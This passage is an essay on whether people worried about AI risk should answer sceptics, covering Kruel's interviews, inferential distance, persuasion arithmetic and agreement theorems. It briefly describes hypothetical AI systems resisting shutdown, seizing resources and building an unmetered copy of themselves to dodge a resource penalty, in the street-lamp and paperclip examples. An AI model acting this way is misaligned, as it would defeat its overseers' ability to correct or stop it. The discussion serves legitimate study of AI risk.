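# Is it worth answering AI-risk sceptics who lack the background?

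## The question and how it arose

Some researchers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Many other people, including distinguished computer scientists, think the idea is silly, and some dismiss it without knowing the arguments for it. Since at least the early 2010s, people who take the risk seriously have disagreed about whether such critics are worth answering. Answering them properly takes hours and may persuade nobody, but ignoring them leaves their objections unanswered in public, and those objections might be right.

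### Kruel's emails and Hayes's reply

An early version of the disagreement grew out of emails that Alexander Kruel sent to academics between 2011 and 2013. Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, asked them a short list of questions about AI risk and published their replies. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the email template, in which Kruel explained that he was not a journalist, that he wanted to gauge how academics saw the subject, and that recipients could ask him for further material. The email contained no argument that AI was dangerous, so anyone who replied straight away was relying on what they already knew.

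In one question, Kruel asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI", by which he meant a general AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, counts 37 interviewees, most of whom seem to have found extinction implausible. Tim Finin of the University of Maryland put the probability at one in a thousand, and Peter Gacs put it near 1%. Michael Dyer, by contrast, thought it certain that humans would lose their dominance, and that they would survive only if the machines chose to keep some of them. A belief that human-level AI was far off does not obviously explain why most interviewees were unworried. Among the twenty people who gave full numerical forecasts, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035, though some of them were already trying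 to build general AI and may have been readier than their colleagues to expect it soon.

Pat Hayes, who had worked in AI since the 1960s, answered the extinction question in a round that Kruel published in 2011 or 2012. "Zero," he wrote. "The whole idea is ludicrous." One of his reasons was that intelligence had too many sides to place on a single scale, so talk of a "human-level" machine meant little. He also thought a machine that learns becomes better informed without becoming more intelligent, which would rule out the runaway self-improvement Kruel had asked about. Finally, he saw no reason why a manufactured system should have feelings about people, friendly or otherwise. He invited Kruel to picture an unworldly boffin who wants to be left alone to think and who answers the questions people bring.

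Some LessWrong commenters were scathing. One called Hayes the most clueless of the interviewees, and another asked what important things any of them had ever discovered. Someone objected that, whatever Hayes had discovered, his position was "a very common one and worth writing a proper response to". Another commenter was much less hopeful about responses of any sort, writing that most people "drastically overestimate the value of talking", and doubly so on complex subjects with large jumps of inference. Someone else argued that a critic's failure to understand an idea that hardly anyone understands is weak evidence for giving up on that critic.

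Kruel defended writing to so many people by arguing that nobody can tell in advance which researcher will have the insight that leads to a dangerous advance, so it helps if all of them have at least heard of the risk. They also have students and colleagues who might hear of it from them. One professor had already told Kruel that the matter was important and that he would now look into it.

Not everyone on LessWrong approved of how Kruel ran the interviews. In the edit history of the site's wiki page, *Interview series on risks from AI*, someone describes the series as "unreflective, poorly thought-out", and there is a complaint that Kruel took too little care to avoid questions that would make respondents disdain the topic. Someone replied in a later edit that Kruel had asked the community to help refine the questions before he started. The complaint affects how to interpret the replies,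 because a flat "zero" in response to an unexpected email from a stranger is a first reaction, and it may reflect the email as much as the recipient's settled opinion.

### What the critics were rejecting

The basic claim of AI risk is that a system much more capable than people, pursuing a goal that differs from what people want, could do enormous harm without any malice. Bengio writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that greater intelligence across more domains means greater risk. The standard example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. In Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he points out that such a machine might want the atoms in human bodies as raw material, and that most possible final goals seem to have similar implications. The reasoning behind this last point is called instrumental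 convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. More computing power would help a machine make paperclips, prove theorems or cure a disease, and being turned off would prevent it from doing any of these.

Given that idea, the unworldly boffin looks less reassuring. A machine whose only goal is to think has a reason to get more hardware and to prevent interruptions, because both would let it think more. Several commenters said so, and one pointed out that "unfriendly" in this debate has never meant hostile. Hayes had argued sensibly that machines would not hate people, but the people worried about AI were not predicting that they would.

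Instrumental convergence is itself open to argument, however, and commenters under Hayes's answers debated it at some length using the example of a street lamp. One side held that even a goal as narrow as keeping a street corner evenly lit would give a powerful system reason to stop people from decommissioning it, and eventually to take control of anything that might interfere with the light. Another commenter replied that no careful designer would specify the goal like that. The system's score could instead be F − G, where F measures how well lit the corner is, counting any brightness within a comfortable band as good and ignoring everything after five years, and G is a penalty that rises ever more steeply as the system uses more resources. Such a system would still resist some threats to the lamp, but it would stop taking precautions once the next one would add more to G than it was likely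 to add to F.

This commenter agreed that a system which maximises without limit would be too dangerous to build, and doubted only that the argument extends to one that settles for good enough. Somebody objected that the lamp could build a copy of itself with no resource meter and let the copy do the work. The reply was that G should cover every resource directed at the goal, whoever spends it, and the objector conceded that this sounded plausible if the accounting included such copies. The exchange did not settle the general question, but two people who both knew the argument moved closer to agreement after a few short comments, in a thread that had started from a dismissal.

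### Inferential distance

The commenter who complained about large jumps of inference was drawing on a LessWrong term, "inferential distance", which means the number of ideas a listener must accept before a given conclusion can make sense to them. The idea comes from *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and was one of the earliest people to write at length about AI risk.

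His main example concerns evolution. A biologist can defend evolution to a physicist by saying that it is the simplest explanation of the facts. The physicist finds this a strong argument, having absorbed a long history, from Newton to Einstein, in which simplicity turned out to be a powerful guide to the truth. Someone without that history finds it only mildly interesting. Simplicity has never seemed much help to them with office politics or a broken car, so they don't see why it should settle where species come from. They conclude that the biologist is in love with a pet theory. The biologist, after failing to persuade them with a seemingly decisive reason, concludes that non-scientists are idiots and that there is no point in talking to them.

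Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake systematically, and he traces it to the conditions in which humans evolved. In a band of at most 200 hunter-gatherers with no writing, he argues, everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who had found a new oasis had to say where it was, but not what an oasis is or why anyone would want to drink from it. Anyone who made a claim with no visible support really was a liar or a fool. This is a guess about prehistory, and the essay cites no experiment for it. The guess isn't needed for the practical observation that explainers tend to go back one step when they need to go back several, and that listeners expect to see the point in one step when it takes more.

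The Hayes exchange gives a sense of how much background the argument requires. To find the boffin alarming, a reader has to accept that a machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything, that more resources would help it with almost any hard question, that a sufficiently capable machine could work out how to get them, and that nothing in the goal of answering questions gives it a reason to stop. None of these ideas is especially difficult, but a reader who lacks even one of them has good grounds for thinking the conclusion absurd.

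Both sides of the dispute on LessWrong could cite this essay in support. If the distance is long, a short reply will fail and a long one will take a lot of work, which seems like a reason not to reply. But Yudkowsky's advice is about how to explain things well. He says a clear argument has to start from what the audience already knows or accepts and lay out the steps from there. He also warns that anyone who hints at special background knowledge will only sound condescending, so "you lack the background" is about the least effective thing to tell a critic, even when it is true.

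### Three kinds of critic

Some AI-risk sceptics, but not all, are separated from the arguments by a long inferential distance. Some have never encountered them, and a few say so. One researcher who did not want to give Kruel a public answer said that he was all for asking people to estimate probabilities, as long as they were well informed about the subject, and that he was not. With someone like this, the main uncertainty is whether they have the time and interest to follow an explanation to the end.

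Other critics know the arguments and reject them. The commenter with the street lamp had heard the story of the narrow goal that ends the world before, and said they liked it less each time. Going over the background again would be useless and rather insulting. It might help to find the crux, the point on which a change of mind would change the conclusion. For this commenter, it was whether designers can write a penalty on resources that a clever system could not get around. Such a critic may also be the most likely to teach the replier something.

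Other critics start from different concepts. Hayes doubted that a human-level machine would soon become a superhuman one, but he also rejected the idea of a scale on which a machine could move from one level to the other. An explanation that begins "once AI reaches human level" therefore assumes something he rejects, and adding more steps afterwards would not persuade him. A proponent would have to restate the argument without the scale, perhaps by describing the particular abilities a machine would need in order to do harm. If the argument cannot be restated without the scale, the argument itself may be at fault.

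Sceptics who are new to the subject are hard to tell from those who have studied it for years, because both can raise the same objections. One commenter under Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #3* sorted the usual responses into three kinds: AI will be fine by default, nobody can guarantee safety so there is no point in trying, or too much worry about danger would deprive people of useful technology. Hayes's replies read like those of someone new to the theory until Kruel asked a follow-up question, and Hayes answered that he knew the field but did not think it relevant to practical AI. Someone who misjudges a sceptic's background will either lecture an expert or argue fine points with a person who does not yet know the basic argument.

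### What a reply is worth

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow if one writes the decision down. The expected value of a reply, compared with saying nothing, is

EV = p·V + A + L − C

where p is the chance that the critic changes their mind and V is the value of that change. A is the value to onlookers, the people who read or hear the exchange without taking part. L is the value of what the replier learns, and C is the cost in time and reputation. If C includes the other things the replier could have done with those hours, a positive total means that replying is the better use of them.

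To take invented numbers, suppose a careful answer to a well-known critic takes 10 hours of the replier's working time. Winning over the critic, who has students and gets invited onto panels, would be worth 200 hours of that time, but the chance of doing so is only 2%. The expected benefit, p·V, is therefore 4 hours. If nobody else reads the answer and the replier learns nothing, the total is 4 − 10 = −6 hours, so the answer is not worth writing. On these assumptions, the chance of persuasion would have to reach 5% to break even.

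Either A or L alone can reverse the decision. If 600 people read the exchange and each gains something worth one minute of the replier's time, A is 10 hours and the total rises to +4, even though the critic is as stubborn as before. If there are no onlookers, but the replier discovers a flaw in their own argument while drafting the answer, and that flaw would have wasted 7 hours of later work, L is 7 and the total is +1.

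A can also be negative. If the chance of persuasion rises to 10%, p·V is 20, and the reply is worth +10 with no onlookers. If a sneering tone then makes readers think worse of a sound argument, at a loss of 12 hours, the total falls to −2. A replier who considers only the critic would overlook this loss. They would also overlook L, which tends to be smallest for people who have already decided that the critic has nothing to teach them.

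The terms are hard to estimate, and people who disagree about replying mostly disagree about particular ones. Those who say that answering is rarely worth it think p is tiny and C is large, and the evidence on long conversations bears on p. Those who want common objections answered properly are counting mainly on A, which depends on how replies and silence affect onlookers. L depends on whether outsiders' objections carry information. Those who place the burden on the people raising the alarm deny that C excuses those people from answering.

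## The case that answering is rarely worth it

People who hold this view first point out how few people are available to answer. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent much of a day arguing about its strategy with three sympathetic critics. These were Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser complains that people throw out ideas about AI safety without thinking hard, because they don't take the problem seriously. He says so few people treat it as anything like a full-time job that "there is almost nobody to engage with". If only a handful of people are doing the research, an afternoon spent answering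 a critic takes time away from it, and the critic may never have spent that long on the subject.

Yudkowsky was especially pessimistic about persuading developers. He said he had "never held out much hope" for going to "a random AGI project" thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and handing over results that would make its system safe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) His reason was mostly technical, since he thought safety had to be part of the design from the beginning and a team that became worried only at the end would have to discard much of what it had built. Someone can accept this and still think early persuasion is worthwhile, because a team that is worried from the start can design for safety and avoid discarding its work.

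Yudkowsky also doubted that early persuasion would work. He thought MIRI probably couldn't convince the field of AI of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a very capable system could have almost any goal, such as making paperclips, though he wouldn't have been too surprised to be wrong. He saw no chance of convincing the field of the next step, the fragility of value, which holds that a future that gets 90% of what people care about right may be worth far less than 90% as much. Muehlhauser's example was a future with everything except consciousness, which would be worth nothing. Yudkowsky ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and unsafe AI. He thought governments could understand only the first three.

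His evidence was mostly personal. At MIT he had talked to a researcher whose work seemed relevant, but the conversation soon turned to why anyone would want an AI's goals to stay fixed, and to the idea that machines are humanity's children, free to go their own way. He also believed that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, had tried to engage academics and failed. Amodei said he would be surprised if the whole field could not be persuaded that a paperclip maximiser was possible. Karnofsky thought that outsiders say foolish things about any subject before it becomes a proper field, and much smarter things once it has some standing. If he is right, the MIT conversation is poor evidence of what the same researcher would say after being given a reason to think about the subject for a month.

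Yudkowsky had just lectured at MIT, and Muehlhauser said he saw engaging academics as a large part of his daily work, so neither MIRI man was refusing to talk to anybody. The view is about rationing the effort of explanation. Part of the difficulty, as one LessWrong commenter pointed out, is that a one-to-one explanation uses up the explainer's time as well as the listener's, and the listener has no good way to make up the loss. So it only happens when the explainer cares what the listener believes or expects something back. A student has reasons to put in the effort, but a sceptic who finds the whole subject silly has no reason to contribute even attention. A written explanation can reach many readers, but the same commenter thought that very little public writing is good enough to save time overall.

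A bad explanation may also do harm, and Alexander Kruel's emails to academics were the standard example. One LessWrong commenter approved of making more researchers aware of the risk, but objected that Kruel wrote to them "in a style that looks crankish". The commenter could "hardly think of a better way to prejudice researchers" against examining their intuitions than a wacky letter full of unconnected, absurd-sounding claims. If that is right, the harm falls mostly on people who write later with better letters, because their readers have already dismissed the subject as crankish.

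Kruel thought this unfair, and pointed out that Muehlhauser had listed the interviews among useful things volunteers could do. He also argued that nobody could put such questions to many researchers without sounding a bit wacky. Telling them to read Yudkowsky's long essays first would not have worked, because they had no reason to suspect Yudkowsky knew anything special. Neither side could show what effect the emails had. The professor who promised to look into the matter counts in Kruel's favour, but a recipient who rolled their eyes and deleted the message left no record, so the harm is plausible but unmeasured.

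### Why explainers misjudge the distance

Yudkowsky's story about prehistoric bands was a guess, but there is better evidence that explainers go back too few steps. In 1990, Elizabeth Newton at Stanford asked some people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs on a table and others to name the songs. The tappers expected listeners to name about half of them, but listeners named only 3 out of 120. Bernstein, Wilson and colleagues (2012) describe the same pattern, in which tappers "greatly overestimated" how many songs listeners would identify. Tappers hear the tune in their heads as they tap, while listeners hear only the taps. The gap can't be assumed to be as large for arguments, because an explanation in words holds much more information than a bare rhythm.

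The Chicago psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly used speech instead, in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002). Each of 40 speakers read 16 ambiguous sentences to a listener, trying to convey one meaning of each. In "Angela killed the man with the gun", for instance, either Angela or the man might have the gun. The speaker then turned away, so as not to see the listener's face, and judged whether the listener had understood. Speakers thought the listener had understood 72% of the time, according to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon. Listeners actually understood 61% of the time.

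The mistakes were lopsided. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, gives rates of 46% for overestimating and 12% for underestimating. Per hundred sentences, the numbers fit if speakers failed to notice 46% of the misunderstandings, about 18 out of 39, and wrongly doubted 12% of the successes, about 7 out of 61. (Both news reports describe the 46% as the share of apparent successes that had really failed, but then the totals don't add up.)

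The average error of 11 percentage points is not very large, but these speakers knew that the sentences were ambiguous and had to convey only one at a time. Listeners were as confident when they misunderstood as when they understood, so asking "does that make sense?" is a poor test of understanding.

Yudkowsky's *Illusion of Transparency* uses Keysar's work to argue that people know what they mean by their words and so expect others to know it too. Keysar and Henly's second experiment complicates this explanation. They told 37 other people the intended meanings and played them recordings of the speakers. These people guessed that listeners had understood 56% of the time, which was slightly too low but closer to the truth than the speakers' guesses. They knew the meaning as well as the speakers did, so the effort of conveying it seems to have caused the speakers' overconfidence. A colleague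 who didn't write a reply may therefore judge its clarity better than the person who did.

Having a lot in common can make the problem worse. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), native Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more when they listened to Spanish than when they listened to Northern Jiangsu Chinese. Mandarin speakers showed the reverse pattern. A computer scientist who hears an AI-risk argument about "agents", "goals" and "intelligence" may similarly overestimate their understanding, because every word is familiar but several are used in unfamiliar ways. This is an extrapolation, since the study tested languages and not technical vocabularies.

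Something similar happened to Steinhardt at the strategy meeting. MIRI had been working on the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty of how a system that reasons by formal proof could trust a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky had told Steinhardt several times that it was not a big obstacle to AI. Steinhardt thought he meant that MIRI expected to get past it without much trouble. Yudkowsky meant that it might never come up, and that he valued it because it was clearly defined enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt had the technical ability to understand this and was willing to listen, but he had still misunderstood it for some time.

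But the misunderstandings went both ways. Karnofsky had once described an AI that would suggest plans in the way Google Maps suggests routes, as an example of a possibility MIRI ought to consider. Yudkowsky took it as a proposal for how to build AI. Karnofsky said he had been careful to rule out that reading in the original post, and Yudkowsky replied that he found such disclaimers unconvincing. Steinhardt noticed that several times that day somebody had quoted a critic as saying something ridiculous, and when the group looked it up, it was less ridiculous. Someone who thinks answering is pointless because critics don't understand the arguments is relying on their own understanding of the critics.

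### The arithmetic of a long chain

If a listener has to accept ten steps before the conclusion makes sense, and has an 80% chance of accepting each one, the chance of accepting them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. So an explanation that is fairly good at every step still fails with nearly nine listeners in ten. To succeed with half of them, it would need about a 93% chance of acceptance at each step.

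In this model, a long chain is hopeless only if the explainer tries each step just once. Suppose the explainer rephrases each step that fails and tries it once more, again with a 0.8 chance of success. The chance that both attempts fail is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so each step succeeds with a chance of 0.96 and the whole chain with a chance of 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66. On average two steps in ten need a second attempt, so the explainer gives only about 12 explanations instead of 10 and succeeds about six times as often.

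To repeat a failed step, the explainer has to know that it failed. If explainers overlook failures as often as Keysar and Henly's speakers did, 46% of the time, they repeat only 54% of the failed steps. Each step then gets through with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.54 × 0.8 ≈ 0.886, and the chain succeeds about 30% of the time. The author of an essay can make second attempts only by guessing in advance where readers will get stuck.

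All of these figures assume that accepting or rejecting one step has no bearing on the next, and that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Neither is true of real people. Some listeners take to the whole way of thinking and others don't. If half of them accept each step with a chance of 0.95 and half with a chance of 0.65, the average is still 0.8, but a single pass now succeeds with about 31% of listeners instead of 11%. Nearly all of the successes come from the first group, which is an argument for choosing whom to talk to. Choosing listeners doesn't improve the odds with the second group, whose chance on a single pass is about 1%.

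Second attempts also succeed less often than they do in the model. Someone who missed a step because of an unfamiliar word may well get it the next time, but someone who rejected it for a reason will probably reject it again unless the explainer addresses that reason. If a repeated step works only 30% of the time, the chain's chance of success falls from 66% to 22%. A listener who finds the conclusion absurd also has grounds for going back and doubting a step they had accepted.

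The multiplication is awkward for the people who invoke it, because it also applies to whether the steps are true. If the conclusion needs ten steps and each has an 80% chance of being true, the conclusion has an 11% chance of being true by that route. A proponent can answer that the steps are much more certain than that, or that there are several routes to the conclusion. But a listener who stops agreeing at step six may still have understood the argument.

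### Muehlhauser and Wang

Even a patient exchange between two well-informed people can fail to settle a disagreement. In April 2012 Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), wrote to Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) contains the eight messages they exchanged in two weeks. Wang accepted that AGI, depending on what the term meant, was likely this century, was a potential existential risk and would need careful effort.

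Much depended on what "AGI" meant. Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Muehlhauser defined it as the capacity to use resources efficiently to optimise the world according to one's preferences. Wang said that Muehlhauser's kind of AGI would never be built. Muehlhauser replied that his definition was broader and included Wang's systems, so his conclusions applied to them too. Wang disagreed, saying that most of Muehlhauser's conclusions were about systems like AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, which wasn't intelligent at all by Wang's definition.

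A real disagreement about goals lay behind the definitions. Wang believed that an adaptive system's goals change constantly with experience, whatever its designers put in at the start. Making it safe would therefore mainly mean educating it, which researchers would have to learn to do by working with "baby AGIs", much as people learn to bring up children. Muehlhauser believed that an advanced system would change its intermediate goals but protect its final ones, because an agent that keeps its present goals is more likely to achieve them. He took this from Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will*, which he cited in his second message. Wang replied, "I cannot access Bostrom's paper, but guess that he made additional assumptions", and Muehlhauser promised to email it to him.

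Muehlhauser quoted the relevant passage only in his last message, on 19 April. Wang replied the next day that they had made their different beliefs clear and that trying to convince each other would not be an efficient use of their time. He added that readers could consider the arguments for themselves, and Muehlhauser let the dialogue end there.

The dialogue between Muehlhauser and Wang is one of the best examples for the case against answering. Both knew the field, were polite and agreed on a good deal at the outset, yet after several thousand words neither had changed the other's mind. They did uncover a fairly narrow crux, which was whether a system that learns new goals from experience has any reason, or any ability, to protect the ones it started with. Bostrom's argument on that point is two sentences long. If Muehlhauser had quoted it in his second message instead of just citing it,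 Wang might have said what he thought was wrong with it. The dialogue ended before they had properly discussed this argument, the one that mattered most, though nobody knows whether discussing it would have changed anything.

Some LessWrong readers thought Muehlhauser had made things worse. In one paragraph he said Yudkowsky had "proclaimed" that people should "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!", and he linked ordinary phrases such as "wrong question" and "hack away at the edges" to LessWrong posts. One reader found this alienating and "potentially condescending". Another said the links insulted Wang by suggesting that Muehlhauser thought him rather dim and in need of LessWrong's teaching. Defenders replied that the dialogue was also meant for the public, and that "wrong question" has a narrower meaning on LessWrong than elsewhere. A long-standing member, who already knew what the paragraph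 meant, thought it wonderfully clear, which fits the experiments on speakers.

One reader called the exchange a clash of tribes but thought the Singularity Institute should take one of Wang's claims seriously. Wang claimed that it may be impossible to work out safe AI entirely on paper, and that researchers may have to build small, controllable versions and see what they do. Karnofsky made a similar point to Yudkowsky the following year. Wang had not persuaded Muehlhauser of this, but the objection was still useful.

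### How cheap agreement could be

A theoretical result gives some reason to expect better from conversation. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners cannot "agree to disagree" if they start from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two estimates must be equal, even if neither knows what evidence the other has.

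Aumann's result left open how long the conversation would take. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find that it might take absurdly long, and that this would explain why honest people disagree. He found the opposite. If two such reasoners simply take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, they come within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of the order of

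1/(δε²).

It takes two people on the order of 1,000 messages to agree within 0.1 with 90% probability, however much they know, and two bits per message are enough. While there is still more than a 10% chance that they differ by more than 0.1, each message gives the recipient new information and changes their estimate. Averaged over everything that might be true, the square of the estimate rises by at least 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 with each message. Since it can never exceed 1, this can happen only about 1,000 times.

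This seems to undercut the complaint about long chains, because two people could come to agree about AI risk just by exchanging probabilities, without going through the background. Aaronson's example shows how far this is from ordinary life. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks it is 90%. After telling Bob her number, Alice should expect his new estimate to be, on average, 90%. Bob would treat her number as a summary of everything she knows and adjust it for his own evidence, which might push him above or below 90%. Hardly anyone who tells a sceptic their probability of human extinction expects the sceptic to respond this way.

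People break the theorem's assumptions when they don't report what they believe, don't trust others to do so, argue for fun, or discard evidence they dislike. The theorem also requires each person to know how the other's evidence would affect the number they state, so that the number can be decoded. It requires a lot of calculation too. Aaronson shows that agents with limited computing power can imitate the ideal conversation, but the work grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which for the example above is an exponent of about a billion. He describes his procedure as not practical.

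The shared prior matters most here. As Aaronson uses the term, it covers how people weigh evidence and even how they interpret ambiguous sentences, so Muehlhauser and Wang, who meant different things by "intelligence", did not have one. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) calculates how many messages agreement takes when the parties must first arrive at a common prior. In the worst case, the number is on the order of N²D, where N is the number of parties and D is the number of possible states of the world. For two people and a question that turns on 20 yes-or-no facts, D is about a million and N²D about four million. The number of messages is no longer small, and it now grows with the complexity of the subject. Inferential distance is arguably a greater obstacle still, because a listener who lacks a concept has no probability to adjust.

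So the theorem helps to answer the case against explaining, but only when two people already share most of their assumptions, as the strategy meeting's participants more or less did. It also raises an uncomfortable question for proponents. Aaronson asks on what grounds anyone can favour their own prior over someone else's, when for all they know the two were switched at birth. Proponents can't answer that critics lack the right intuitions, since critics can say the same about them.

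Two people can also agree and still be wrong. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that Aaronson's result does not establish when the agreed estimate is approximately correct. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) draws a related distinction between agreeing and reaching the belief that the two would have held after pooling all their information. Only the second is much use to someone who replies to find out the truth as well as to win.

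### What the replier might learn

The case for rationing replies is mostly based on what the critic gains. The expected-value formula also includes what the replier learns, which people may be bad at predicting. *Talking with strangers is surprisingly informative* (Atir, Wald and Epley, 2022) reports seven experiments, most of which used ten-minute conversations between strangers. Participants rated beforehand how much they expected to learn, and afterwards how much they had learned. In the second experiment, the average rose from 4.66 to 6.12, whether or not the researchers had told people to try to learn something.

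In a later experiment, people wrote down what they expected to learn from a conversation and then what they had learned. The later descriptions were more concrete, and outside raters who read both saw more learning in them, so the gap wasn't just politeness. People didn't have a low opinion of their partners either; if anything, they expected to learn more in general from their partners than their partners would from them. They underestimated how much they would learn because they couldn't picture what would come up.

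If people also underestimate how much they learn from arguments about AI, those who ration their replies would be leaving out a benefit they cannot foresee. But a pleasant ten-minute conversation with a stranger in a Chicago park is very different from an argument with a hostile professor, and learning what a stranger does for a living is not the same as finding a flaw in your own theory. In the experiments, people talking to friends, spouses or relatives did not significantly underestimate their learning, and people who spent the ten minutes surfing the web, where they chose what to look at, predicted theirs fairly accurately.

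Someone who has heard "just unplug it" two hundred times can mostly predict the next conversation about it, and is probably right to expect little from it. A first conversation with a critic like Wang, who starts from a different account of what intelligence is, is much harder to predict. People who choose which sceptics to answer by how much they expect to learn are therefore more likely to undervalue a conversation with a critic like Wang than another one about unplugging.

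## The case for answering common objections properly

Alexander Kruel agreed that the distance was long, but thought this was a reason to write a better explanation. Someone on LessWrong asked him what to do about people who ask questions and then say they have no time to read the documents that answer them. Kruel had by then written to more than 400 AI researchers, and many had told him that his fears came from a lack of knowledge and that he should come back when he had enough background to ask intelligent questions. Kruel replied to the question that one could always tell people the same thing, but then nobody learns anything, because everyone thinks they are obviously right and the others are idiots.

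Kruel recommended responding as evolutionary biologists did when creationists attacked them, by writing a book, or at least documents that people without the background could read. He did not want anyone to send critics to hundreds of blog posts that had little to do with their question, or to papers that only someone with a doctorate in machine learning could follow. His model was *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to Kruel, Dennett starts with the nonsense people have talked about evolution over the past few hundred years, and mentions several times that creationists helped biologists sharpen their arguments. Kruel added that laymen found the creationists' arguments strong, though experts often found them poor.

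The other commenter asked what one should do during the years it takes to write the book, and whether the advice would change if one mistakenly thinks one is right. Kruel said it would not. In the meantime, he said, people should talk about the subject as much as possible, even if they talk "bullshit", because that is the raw material for a good book on dissolving it. The commenter disagreed with the advice to talk as much as possible. They admired Dennett's willingness to deal with bad arguments, but pointed out that he also dismisses vast amounts of material once he decides it is no longer worth his time.

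Kruel's "no" is fairly well justified, since someone who is wrong has at least as much to gain as someone who is right from writing out the whole argument where others can check it. The advice to keep talking is harder to defend, given the complaint that Kruel's own emails had made the subject look cranky. The comparison with biology also makes the people worried about AI look better supported than they are, because Dennett, writing in 1995, had more than a century of evidence to draw on, while the case for AI risk is largely a forecast.

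The books eventually appeared: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, in 2025. The reviewer in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* had needed a simple, clear argument for a near-outsider, but had found Yudkowsky's thoughts on AI scattered through more than a million words of essays, and popular books too light. The 2025 book mostly provided that argument.

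### Four premises

The argument for answering common objections has four premises: many people share the objection, so one answer serves them all; the critic has students, colleagues or political influence; writing an answer exposes gaps in the writer's own case; and silence looks like having no answer.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct the three objections they consider most popular in the media. One is that humanity will have plenty of chances to stop a dangerous AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer is "don't build one".

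A written answer doesn't have to be very persuasive to be worthwhile. Suppose a conversation takes two hours and helps one sceptic in ten, while an essay takes 40 hours and helps one reader in a hundred. Conversations then help one person for every 20 hours of work, so the essay does better once it has more than 200 readers. But sceptics raise many different objections. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes the arguments that market prices show no sign that investors expect superintelligence soon, that people are biased towards predicting apocalypses, and that we would have seen alien AIs by now if they were possible. An essay answering the objection that we could just switch an AI off wouldn't address any of these.

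Some critics are clearly influential too. Officials at the British Foreign Office, who might one day have to act on the answer, have asked an AI-safety researcher whether someone could just unplug a dangerous system. Their influence makes it more worthwhile to persuade such critics, but no easier. Schmidt's position did shift, and by 2023 he was telling a meeting of chief executives that AI posed an existential risk, though Swoboda and colleagues note that he was more worried about malicious people than about a superintelligence. There is no evidence that a reply to his 2016 question contributed to this change.

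Answering objections may also expose gaps in one's own argument. Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, wrote his list of 22 questions and answers partly for himself, because he would "really like to be convinced" that there was no need to worry. He finished it more convinced that AI risks of all kinds needed attention. His argument may have survived a fair test, or it may be hard to test an argument by writing both sides of the dialogue. Replies from other people may be a better test. In *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, a blogger who had announced that he was no longer an AI doomer changed his mind about one part of his argument and argued more strongly for another after receiving hundreds of responses.

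Proponents can also find gaps without help from newcomers. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists the holes she sees in an argument she had put together from many conversations among people who take the risk seriously. For someone who wants to know where the case is weak, her list is probably a better place to start than Schmidt's question.

A non-answer can look dismissive to the critic it is aimed at. When the journalist Ezra Klein asked Yudkowsky about critics who think AI progress is stalling well short of superintelligence, Yudkowsky said he'd had to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn". The computer scientist Cal Newport, one of those critics, cites the remark in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* as an example of people falling back on dismissal or anger when questioned. Newport was a target of the joke, so his reaction doesn't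 show what neutral listeners thought. Finding that out would take experiments on audiences.

The Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) describes what it is like to be unable to judge competing arguments. As a young man, the writer read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history and found it so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to those rebuttals. If nobody had published a rebuttal, he might have gone on believing Velikovsky. But his opinion depended on what he had read last, so a published answer makes both sides seem equally convincing to readers like him without showing them which is right.

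### "We can just switch it off"

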